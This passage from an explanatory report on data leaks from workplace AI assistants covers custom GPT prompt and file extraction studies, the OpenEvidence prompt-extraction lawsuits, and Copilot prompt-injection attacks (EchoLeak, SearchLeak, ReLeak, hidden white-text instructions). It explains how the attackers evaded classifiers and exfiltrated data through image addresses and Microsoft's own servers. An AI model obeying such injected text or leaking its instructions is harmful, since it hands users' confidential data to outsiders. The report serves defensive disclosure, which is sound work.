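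Encryption stopped the rival assistants more often, but it also kept them from reading the file for employees entitled to it. The exceptions involved Claude and the Excel add-ins. When a file was open in Excel, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised text that the label prohibited anyone from extracting, presumably because Excel had already decrypted it for the user.

Claude's decrypted preview is harder to explain, and Microsoft gives no reason for it. The only difference between this file and the one Claude could not decrypt was a rule that blocked Copilot, which should not have made the file easier for Claude to read. Office 365 IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026), an independent look at the product, reports that Claude could open any document it found unless an encrypting label stopped it, which supports the first result.

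Microsoft's own search may have supplied the text for Claude's rough summary of a file on a restricted site, because the restriction did not cover search results until late July, two months after the test.

Microsoft was testing its competitors and used the results to recommend Copilot and its own connectors. It doesn't report how many times it ran each test, which matters because an assistant can give different answers to the same request. It also left email out of the comparison, three months after Copilot's rule had failed on email.

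### Copies that keep old permissions

A live connector fetches a file from SharePoint when the user asks a question, so Microsoft checks the permissions at that moment. A synced connector copies files to the assistant's own servers in advance, which makes searching faster. Microsoft found that ChatGPT's and Gemini's synced connectors applied SharePoint's permissions as they stood at the last sync.

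Suppose Brellow used a synced connector that updated every night at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the IT team finds that all staff can open the supplier margins folder and restricts it to the six buyers. SharePoint now has the correct access list, but the connector's copy still has the old one. For the next 17 hours, Priya could still get answers about margins from the assistant. The same could happen if the team had added a confidentiality label instead.

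Microsoft did not measure the delay, which it says depends on how often the connector syncs and whether it copies everything or only part. A sync that checked only for changed text could miss a permissions change for much longer than a night.

The finding no longer applies to ChatGPT. On 14 August 2026, OpenAI disabled the connections that individual users had set up and began deleting the copied data. By 16 October it had also retired administrator-managed syncing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The replacement searches SharePoint live with the user's own permissions, as OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes.

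Anthropic says that Claude's connector retrieves data only during a query and doesn't cache file content. This fits with Microsoft attaching its warning about old permissions only to ChatGPT and Gemini, not to Claude. A connector that works this way still sends the retrieved text to another company.

Several rivals can now exclude labelled files too, but each has its own settings. ChatGPT administrators can block chosen SharePoint sites and labels, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Atlassian says that blocking a label in its assistant, Rovo, hides the files from search at once, but copies stay in Rovo's index until the next full scan. Glean, a search assistant for companies, can leave labelled files out of its index, but customers have to ask Glean's staff to set this up.

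A company that uses several assistants therefore has to enter its confidential labels in each one and test each one separately. The controls also differ in detail. ChatGPT's control for Outlook, for example, checks the label on an email but not the labels on its attachments, so it could let through a confidential spreadsheet attached to an unlabelled message.

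## Custom assistants that reveal their instructions and files to users

Copilot searches files that stay in the company's storage, where each file keeps its access control list. A company can also build an assistant for a single job by writing a system prompt and uploading a few files. The uploaded copies don't keep their access lists, so anyone who can chat with the assistant may be able to obtain them, along with the prompt.

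The best-known assistants of this kind are custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and will retire them on 11 December 2026, or two months later for some customers, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Their replacements also combine written instructions with reference material, so the research on GPTs is still useful.

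### How a builder's material reaches the user

Suppose Tomasz trains the 200 independent repairers who fix Brellow's ovens, and he builds a GPT to help them find faults. He writes in the instructions that a repairer should test the wiring before ordering a new control board, and that Brellow will pay for a repair after the warranty ends if the customer has complained twice. He also uploads the service manual and a spreadsheet of parts prices, in which a hidden column lists what Brellow pays for each part.

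Apart from the hidden column, Tomasz has done what OpenAI recommends. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises builders to put "rules, tone, and workflow guidance in instructions" and to upload handbooks or internal content as "knowledge", up to 20 files per GPT.

The model receives its material as one text, so it can repeat the instructions or a passage from a file as easily as it can use them. Models are supposed to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out that they still do so imperfectly.

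Files can also leak if the builder switches on Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs short programs, for instance to add up a column of prices. It works on the original file instead of selected passages. A repairer who got hold of Tomasz's spreadsheet could unhide the column and see Brellow's costs.

### What researchers got out of custom GPTs

Within a week of the launch, The Decoder (2023) reported that users could download a builder's files by asking for them. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) then found that most of the GPTs tested revealed both their prompts and their files. According to *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI began warning builders that users could download files when Code Interpreter was on, and switched the tool off by default for new GPTs.

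In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured file leakage on a much larger scale. They started with the GPT Store's data on 651,022 GPTs as of July 2024, of which 154,870 had uploaded files. They talked to 1,466 GPTs, most of them popular, and recorded both the replies and the data that OpenAI's server sent to the browser in the background. They ran the Code Interpreter test on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files. They found five leakage routes.

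| Route | What a user could obtain | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| The store's data about each GPT | Number, types and ID codes of the files | All 154,870 GPTs with files |
| The message that starts a conversation | Titles, types and sizes of the files | Every conversation |
| Messages from the GPT's file search | Full text of a file | 55.3% of files in the tested GPTs |
| Code Interpreter | The original file | 284 of 296 GPTs (95.95%) with the tool on, none of 154 with it off |
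| Asking in the chat | Titles and sometimes contents | Titles 84% accurate with the tool on, 65% with it off |

The first three routes have little to do with language models. OpenAI's server sent the browser more than the page displayed, and anyone who inspected the traffic could read the rest. The server also seemed to send the smallest files first, up to a total of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a short price list was more exposed than a long manual.

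The Code Interpreter route exposed the most. OpenAI had blocked users from downloading a builder's files, but not new files that the tool created during a conversation. Shen and colleagues estimated that about 79,800 GPTs in the store were vulnerable to this, with 388,656 files in total.

Asking in the chat was the least reliable method, because some GPTs listed only a few of their files and others listed files that didn't exist. Studies that count whatever an assistant prints as a leak can therefore overstate the problem.

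Two of the researchers read through 566 of the PDFs and classed 163 (28.80%) as copyright infringements, 365 as probably legitimate and 38 as unclear. The infringing files included textbooks from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and internal training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. The researchers also list "internal annual information forms" from a listed company worth about $400 million. Canadian listed companies publish a document of that name, so these forms may have been less secret than the word "internal" suggests.

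These categories concern copyright, not confidentiality. An internal handbook without a copyright notice would not have counted among the 163, so the study is much stronger evidence of how easily files could be extracted than of how many described a company's procedures. The researchers extracted the files as a test and did not investigate whether anyone else had done so. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report.

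Twelve GPTs with Code Interpreter enabled did not release their files. Six had a technical fault, and the builders of the other six had instructed them not to disclose anything. File search still revealed the text of the files in the six with those instructions.

The researchers then tested three such instructions on nine GPTs of their own, each holding four documents. Long, stern confidentiality rules failed every time. With a short instruction that explicitly forbade downloads, only one document leaked. The test was small, but it suggests that Tomasz should leave Code Interpreter off and not rely on the wording of his instructions. A builder who raised the same worry on OpenAI's forum, in *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, got the reply that there was no reasonable way to protect the files from users.

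### Why telling the assistant to keep quiet rarely works

System prompts leak at similar rates. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 assistants on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store, Quora's Poe and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Of the 1,200 assistants, 1,064 leaked their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. An earlier study, cited in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable.

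Some attackers ask outright for an assistant's instructions or files, and others attach the request to an innocent question or tell the model to ignore what came before. They may also ask for the text in another form, such as a translation. More technical attackers use software to search for strings of words that make a leak more likely.

Since a model can invent a plausible prompt, Yang and colleagues asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. For the rest, they sent the same request ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven replies agreed in content and two researchers accepted it. They did not identify the platform behind each rate, so the rate for OpenAI's store is unknown.

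About 52% of the leaking assistants had instructions not to reveal the prompt. To find out why these failed, the researchers examined three small open models. When a model produces a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, known as attention, that determines how much influence the earlier word has. They calculated

share = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the words of the protective instruction and A_adv the average on the words of the attacker's request. A share of 0.5 means equal attention. In successful attacks the share tended to be lower than in failed ones, from the first word of the reply onwards.

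They trace this to how the model calculates attention. It scores each earlier word for its relevance to the reply, then converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. The attacker's words score slightly higher than the protective instruction because the reply is a response to them, and the exponential widens the gap. A word that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. This only shows that leaks and low attention to the protective instruction occur together. But the researchers also built a defence that shifts attention back to that instruction, and it reduced leaks, which makes their explanation more convincing.

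Better protection has usually meant worse answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means the whole prompt leaked, the three models scored between 5 and 7 with extra protective wording. Two methods that replace the readable prompt with learned numbers brought the leak score below 2, but the usefulness of ordinary answers fell from 6–7.6 to 4–5.3. Yang and colleagues report that their defence protects about as well and keeps answers over 33% more usable. Only someone with access to the model's weights can apply it, so Tomasz would have to wait for OpenAI to do so.

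### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A group of American lawsuits raised the question of whether a competitor may legally extract a system prompt. OpenEvidence runs an assistant that answers medical questions and offers the full version free to licensed medical professionals only. On 26 February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts.

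OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie had registered using the professional identification number of a medical worker in Florida, and that he and Pathway had then made dozens of attempts to extract the system prompt, often by adding the request to a routine question about a drug. The company accused them of trade secret theft, computer fraud, bypassing copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition. OpenEvidence called the prompt one of its "crown jewels", but conceded that the full scope of what Pathway had obtained "remains unclear".

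Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. It called the suit speculative and an attempt to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*. It also argued that OpenEvidence had not shown access to any non-public information, and that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering (finding out how a product works by examining it), according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site.

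Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. To win a claim, the owner must also show that a rival improperly acquired, used or disclosed it, for example through theft or misrepresentation. Reverse engineering is a proper means under the Act.

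The measures a company takes to protect a trade secret must be reasonable but need not be perfect, so the company keeps its legal protection even if someone gets past them. OpenEvidence pointed to its legal terms, its restrictions on who could have an account, and the guardrails meant to stop the model from disclosing the prompt. But if a model discloses information easily, that may show the information was never secret, as Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) notes.

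The leak rates support both sides. A company that knows nearly nine in ten assistants leak their prompts can hardly argue that protective wording alone is a reasonable measure, though it could reply that stronger protection would have ruined its product. The account restriction looks like OpenEvidence's better argument because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It also weakens the defence of reverse engineering, since anyone may buy a competitor's product and analyse it, but someone who uses a doctor's identity to get access has misrepresented himself. None of this would have helped if OpenEvidence could not prove that Pathway had actually obtained the prompt.

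Brellow would have a weaker case than OpenEvidence if Tomasz had sent his link to 200 outside repairers without asking them to keep anything confidential.

The courts never decided the question. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence was suing, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October but kept the right to refile it and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, at about the same time.

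In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence gave up its trade-secret claims. Bloomberg Law reported that Judge Richard Stearns let it pursue claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and let Doximity pursue counterclaims that included defamation. On 15 October 2026 OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had agreed to settle in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Five days later *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported that they had settled. A company that wants to protect a prompt should probably rely first on its terms of use and its control over accounts, since those support the kinds of claim the judge allowed.

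### What belongs in a system prompt

Developers can easily follow OWASP's advice not to count on a prompt staying secret when it comes to passwords and digital keys. Yang and colleagues found passwords or keys in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, including the prompt of a travel planner whose developer had pasted in the key to a mapping service. Another 4.7% contained material from private documents. But every leaked prompt contained the assistant's tasks and working rules, in enough detail for someone to copy the assistant.

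A builder can't remove those rules without removing what makes the assistant useful. Without his instructions, Tomasz's GPT would be ordinary ChatGPT with a manual attached. The same is true of the workspace agents OpenAI launched in April 2026, which carry out tasks for a team. They are meant to turn knowledge scattered across a company into reusable workflows, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. OpenAI's accountants built one for parts of their monthly close, and good instructions for such an agent are, in effect, a written accounting procedure.

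Tomasz should delete the cost column before uploading the spreadsheet. Brellow could move the rule about paying for repairs after the warranty ends into its own software, so that the GPT sends an oven's serial number and gets back only "covered" or "not covered". The advice on wiring can stay in the GPT, since every repairer ought to know it.

Instructions are hard to protect when they are valuable and no simple lookup can replace them, such as OpenEvidence's rules for answering doctors. The company has to put these in the prompt and limit the damage from leaks, mainly by choosing who gets an account and what they agree to. These measures don't stop an intruder from reading the prompts in the assistant's database, where those of McKinsey's Lilli were exposed.

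Plugins, OpenAI's replacement for custom GPTs, handle files better than instructions. A plugin can contain connections to other services and skills, which are packages of instructions, examples and code. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a new workspace plugin starts out private, and its owner can share it with named people or with anyone in the workspace who has the link. The model still has to read the instructions, so users can probably extract them.

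The spreadsheet, however, could stay in SharePoint, because a plugin can reach only what the connected account has permission to open. That would work for Brellow's staff, but the outside repairers have no Brellow accounts, so Tomasz would have to create 200 of them or keep handing out copies.

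## Emails and links that make Copilot hand data to outsiders

The repairers could question Tomasz's GPT because he had sent them a link to it. Only a company's own staff can use Copilot, but a stranger can email Priya, and Copilot reads her mail. If the email contains a prompt injection, Copilot may search Brellow's files on the stranger's behalf.

### Three conditions for a leak

Such an attack works only if the assistant can read private data, reads text that a stranger wrote, and has some way to send information out.

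Suppose a stranger's email contains instructions for Copilot to find Brellow's supplier margins and send them back. If Priya doesn't have permission to open the margins, Copilot can't find them. If Copilot skips mail from outside the company, the instructions never reach the model. If Copilot has no way to send data outside the company, the margins may appear in an answer on Priya's screen, but the stranger won't receive them.

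Companies rarely remove any of the three completely, because each one makes the assistant useful. Priya, for example, wants Copilot to read the returns handbook and summarise what customers write. The ways data can get out are harder to spot, because few of them look like a way of sending anything. Alice sent the secret herself in the earlier example of Bob's email about a meeting, but in the three sets of flaws below, nobody at the victim's company had to send anything.

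### EchoLeak: an email nobody had to open

Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the group published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The group's head explains the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

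"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email has no effect, though, until she asks Copilot a question and its search picks the email as relevant. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email with many headings, such as a guide for new staff and a guide to taking leave, and repeated the same instructions under each. Search software often splits long texts into pieces and indexes each piece separately, so an email like this can match questions on many subjects.

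The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When an answer contains an image, the browser automatically requests it from that address. Whoever runs the server there can read the whole address, including any words added at the end, even if the image doesn't exist.

Four of Microsoft's defences should have prevented this. Microsoft scans text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format.

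A third defence allowed the Copilot page to load images only from a list of websites, most of them Microsoft's own. One of the permitted addresses belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, as the rule required, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker's. Copilot also normally cites its sources, which might have drawn Priya's attention to the strange email. But the email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

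The attacker could get anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. If Priya had asked about parental leave, the attacker might have gotten the leave policy and her earlier questions about refunds.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and listed it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia believes that neither settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack. Brellow's administrators could have reduced what Copilot was able to retrieve, but only Microsoft could close the route by which data got out.

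### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

The security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak* a year later, on 15 June 2026. In this attack, the victim has to click a link, which could arrive by email, Teams or WhatsApp. The link leads to Microsoft's own website, so software that blocks suspicious links lets it through.

The link opens Copilot's search page for company data with a question already filled in. Microsoft meant this feature for ordinary searches, but Copilot also followed any instructions in the question, as though the user had typed them. The stranger could therefore give Copilot instructions without it having to read an email.

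Varonis' example told Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image address. Microsoft had a defence against this too. Once Copilot finished an answer, the page converted any code in it to harmless text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the image before the conversion.

The browser could load images only from approved sites, including Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing can look up an image from its address, and its servers visit that address to do so. In this case, they visited the attacker's server and delivered the title of the email.

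Email titles often contain login codes, which a thief could use to get into another account. The attacker could also reach more data than with EchoLeak, because the instructions started a new search that could cover everything the victim could open, including mail, meeting notes, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The victim might have noticed Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then giving an odd answer.

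Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it critical, but it scored only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The Next Web attributes this to the victim having to click a link. That score seems low for a company the size of Brellow, where an attacker can send the link to 600 people and needs only one to click.

### ReLeak: one email, three routes out

Cato Networks, another security firm, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak kept testing Copilot under the name Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

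All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot read while answering an employee's ordinary question. Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the email. Copilot then looked up confidential information that the employee had permission to open, and the information reached the attacker by one of three routes.

| What the email made Copilot do | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
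|---|---|---|
| Put an image in its answer, with the data in the image's address | Bing fetched the address from the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |
| Create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it | Microsoft's background software visited the link | 11 November 2026 |
| Run a short program in its code interpreter | The program sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |

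The second route could work even after the user had closed the chat, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The third is perhaps the most surprising, because Microsoft had written in its documentation that the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where Copilot runs programs) blocked outgoing connections. Each route alone was enough to leak data, and the researchers didn't demonstrate all three together.

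Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine calls Microsoft's reaction prompt, which is fair for the code interpreter, but the Bing route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after the report. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, points out that customers had nothing to install because the fixes were on Microsoft's servers.

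### Did anyone attack a real company?

There is no public evidence that anyone used these flaws to steal data. The evidence against exploitation is strongest for EchoLeak, where Ravia reports that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Varonis describes SearchLeak as its own demonstration and names no victims. Two days later ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, said there had been no reports of active exploitation. Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak.

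Some sources use wording that suggests real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers in its headline to a "new ReLeak campaign" that aims to steal data from victims, but the article reports no evidence of real attacks, and the hackers were Cato's researchers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, calls the exploit the first "real-world" one of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use.

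Faisal's introduction says that Microsoft reported no affected customers from ReLeak, but the article says only that Cato is not aware of any. The difference matters because Microsoft runs the servers and could look for traces of an attack, whereas Cato would mostly depend on someone telling it.

A victim might not have known that data had been taken. The wording of the EchoLeak email kept Copilot from citing it, and in all three cases some of the data could leave through Microsoft's own servers. So outsiders could have reached information at companies using Copilot, and nobody outside Microsoft is in a good position to prove that none did.

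### How permissions set the size of the loss

An attacker who takes over a Copilot session can reach whatever the user can. Suppose a stranger hijacks Priya's session. If Brellow's permissions are tight, the stranger can reach her mail, the service desk's folder and the handbooks that all staff can read. That is still a loss, since it includes the refund rule. But if a careless manager has shared the purchasing and personnel folders with everyone, the same attack also exposes supplier margins, the pricing spreadsheet and the pay files.

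Oversharing also makes the attack more likely to succeed. Six of Brellow's 600 employees are supposed to see the margins. If only those six can open them, an attacker who hijacks a random employee's session has a 1% chance of reaching the margins, and one who hijacks ten has about a 10% chance. If all staff can open the folder, hijacking any employee's session is enough.

A well-informed attacker could write directly to Brellow's buyers, whose names may be on a networking site, instead of choosing recipients at random. Tight permissions don't protect the margins in that case, but they do force the attacker to find the right people and succeed with one of them.

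The victim's permissions mattered less in EchoLeak, where the attacker got only what was already in the conversation. In SearchLeak and ReLeak, Copilot searched for more data, so the loss depended on what the victim could open.

An image address has room for only a short text, so stealing a customer database this way would be slow. But a working rule such as "offer credit first, then refund up to €300" fits easily, and Copilot can summarise a long spreadsheet before sending it. ReLeak's third route could probably have carried much more, because a program can send any number of messages.

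ThaiCERT therefore advises companies to review who has access to what, to limit the harm from similar flaws. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who thinks companies relied too much on friction, is sceptical of this approach too. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends watching for misuse and reacting quickly.

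In these attacks, a warning might have come too late. A SearchLeak request left the browser before Copilot had finished its answer. Brellow could still have used monitoring to find out what it had lost and stop a second theft, so monitoring is worth having in addition to tight permissions.

### Why new flaws follow the fixes

These attacks all exploit the same weakness. The model receives everything as one text, so it can't reliably tell the user's instructions from content it is only meant to read. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of Reprompt, an earlier attack found by Varonis on the consumer version of Copilot. Cato blames the same weakness for ReLeak.

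Microsoft's fixes mostly closed a particular route or blocked a particular wording, and Reprompt and SearchLeak show how little that can achieve. In August 2025 Varonis reported Reprompt, which also used a link with a question in it, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis then found that the same kind of link worked in the company version of Copilot. Microsoft patched SearchLeak's route through Bing by mid-June, and within about two months Cato reported another leak through Bing.

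*Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the most direct test of such fixes, which researcher Håkon Måløy ran on Copilot in Word. He hid instructions in a document, in white text on a white background. When Copilot used the document as a source for a report, it halved every financial figure and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. This attack exploits the same weakness, though it corrupts data rather than sending it out.

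Microsoft first blocked Måløy's exact wording and then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the wording, and the attack worked again, even on the later GPT-5.6. It still worked when he published his findings on 28 July 2026, almost five months after he reported them. He withheld the full text of his instructions and reported no attacks by others.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several lesser-known flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. Varonis also discovered CoSnitch, which concerned the consumer version. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis' researchers asked Copilot why it refused certain requests and used its explanations to work out how to get past the safeguards.

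Each feature Microsoft adds to Copilot, such as saving files or running programs, may give attackers another route for getting data out. Two of ReLeak's three routes depended on such features. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its researchers got past Microsoft's classifier with an email in both years.

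### The case for several layers of filters

Microsoft uses several imperfect defences against these attacks. According to The Hacker News, these include classifiers that look for malicious prompts, a separate product that inspects incoming email, and safeguards that check retrieved text while Copilot is working. Microsoft acknowledges that the classifiers may not be available everywhere in Copilot.

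There is a good argument for layered defenses. Varonis notes that SearchLeak needed all three of its steps, so Microsoft could have stopped it by blocking any one of them. Suppose a company has three filters, each of which independently stops 90% of malicious emails. Then only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, gets past all three. Most attackers would give up, and Microsoft can repair a broken layer for all its customers at once.

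If each version of an email has a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 1,000 different versions has a 63% chance that at least one does, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The attacker can test them on their own Copilot account, where no victim will see the failures, and AI agents can write them, as they did for Cato. The attacker can then send a working version to many companies until Microsoft notices it. Real filters also aren't independent, because a politely worded email that gets past one may get past the next.

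Ravia proposes a stricter separation, in which text from outside the company can't make the model use data from inside it. This would address the root problem, but it conflicts with Priya's normal work, in which a customer writes about a broken oven and Copilot drafts a reply from the internal handbook. To allow this, the software would have to tell a customer's request from an attacker's, which the classifier already fails to do. An even stricter rule, under which Copilot could use a passage only if everyone involved was cleared to read it, would keep the handbook out of the reply. Separation is also difficult because, in Måløy's attack, Copilot copies a stranger's instructions into a Brellow report, where they look like Brellow's own text.

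The routes by which data leaves may be easier to close, since they are ordinary software that engineers can test without predicting how a model will interpret an email. Varonis recommends making answers safe when the browser displays them and checking the list of approved sites for any that will visit an address on request, as Bing and the Teams service did. Microsoft would have to repeat this check for every new feature, and it can't rely on its documentation to establish that a route is closed, given what happened with the code interpreter.

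## Unprotected access to McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli

In February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up in London, showed that an outsider could directly read the database behind Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. In the Copilot attacks, by contrast, a stranger had to get the assistant to find a company's data and send it out. CodeWall says its software got in without a password and could have read tens of millions of chats, along with the research that McKinsey's consultants rely on.

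### What Lilli holds

McKinsey sells advice, so its methods are a large part of its business. When the firm launched Lilli in 2023, its knowledge was spread over more than 40 collections, which McKinsey (2023) expected to supply over 100,000 documents and interview transcripts. These included playbooks, which describe how to carry out a type of project. Lilli answers a consultant's question with a summary of the five to seven most relevant items, with links and the names of colleagues who know the subject. Finding that material used to take about two weeks at the start of a project.

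About a year after Lilli's launch, 72% of the firm was using it and sending more than 500,000 prompts a month, according to a McKinsey case study. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals* that employees could also use ChatGPT, but McKinsey let them enter confidential client data only in Lilli. Chats in Lilli therefore probably describe clients' businesses as well as McKinsey's own work.

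Lilli's settings also reflect the firm's habits. In a McKinsey podcast, Erik Roth, the senior partner who led the project, said his team had tuned Lilli to recognise what consultants mean by a question and to answer in a "McKinsey-esque" form.

### How the agent got in

CodeWall's product is an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in a company's systems as an attacker would. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says it gave the agent only McKinsey's domain name. The agent found a public copy of the technical documentation for Lilli's programming interface, the set of entry points through which other software sends requests to Lilli. The documentation listed more than 200 entry points, 22 of which did not require a login.

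One of the 22 unprotected endpoints saved users' searches to the database. Each request to save a search contained labels, such as "user" and "search text", with an entry for each. Lilli's software handled the entries safely, as text to store, but copied the labels straight into the command it sent to the database. Anyone who sent a request with an invented label could therefore add to the command, and the database would carry out the addition.

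This kind of flaw is called SQL injection, after the language of database commands, and programmers have known about it since the 1990s. Lilli's error messages repeated the invented labels, which helped the agent work out how the command was built. CodeWall says the agent was receiving live data after fifteen attempts.

SQL injection resembles prompt injection, but programmers know how to prevent it reliably, for instance by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

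A second flaw let the agent read individual employees' search histories, because the software didn't check whether users were allowed to see the records they requested. CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack had used $20 worth of AI processing.

The agent found the flaw on 28 February, and CodeWall emailed McKinsey the next day. On 2 March McKinsey's head of security asked for details, and the firm closed the open entry points, took its development environment offline and hid the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

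McKinsey's rules should have prevented this. Its *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) requires systems to refuse access unless it has been explicitly granted, and requires a second proof of identity for applications that hold confidential data. It also provides for outside specialists to test the firm's applications. Price says that neither those specialists nor McKinsey's own tools found the flaw in more than two years. CodeWall tried a widely used free scanner, which also missed the flaw. Most such tools test what someone enters in a field, not the field's name.

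It isn't clear how long the entry points were open, which determines how much time others had to find the same flaw. On the discussion site Hacker News, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that, at least a year earlier, staff could reach Lilli only through McKinsey's private network and with a company login. If that is true, the entry points were open for less than the two years that Price's remark suggests.

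### What a rival could have learned

CodeWall's figures cover very different kinds of material, and for some of them the text itself may not have been readable.

| Material | CodeWall's count | What CodeWall says was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Full text, unencrypted |
| Files | 728,000 | File names and download links |
| Research passages | 3.68 million | The passages, with their storage locations |
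| Custom assistants | 384,000, in 94,000 workspaces | Their number and organisation |
| Model configurations | 95, for 12 types of model | System prompts, safeguards and technical details |

A rival would learn the most about McKinsey's current work from the chats. The total number of messages is believable. At 500,000 prompts a month, staff would have sent 16 million between July 2023 and February 2026, and Lilli's replies would double that to 32 million. Use was still growing when McKinsey published the monthly figure.

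According to the Hacker News commenter, anyone with the chats could identify nearly every project McKinsey had under way. They could also see how a team works, from the first questions it asks to the points it drops. Adi Pradhan, an associate partner, said in McKinsey's launch article that he used Lilli to look for weaknesses in his team's arguments before meetings. A rival bidding for the same client would find such a chat more useful than the finished presentation.

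Probably only the names of the 728,000 files and links to them were reachable. CodeWall's headline figure is for "files", but the text beneath it refers to sensitive file names and a direct download link "for anyone who knew where to look". The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes the figure as a list of file names. It also quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files were stored separately and "never at risk". Several later accounts still describe 728,000 exposed files.

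It is still unclear whether the links worked. CodeWall published no evidence that it had opened a file through one, and the denial comes from an unnamed source, not from McKinsey's public statement. A link can be useless to an outsider if the storage system checks who is requesting the file. But file names alone can reveal a good deal. If McKinsey worked for Brellow, a competitor who saw the file name "Brellow supplier renegotiation, phase 2" would learn who the client was, what the project was about and that it had at least two stages, but not which suppliers Brellow meant to drop.

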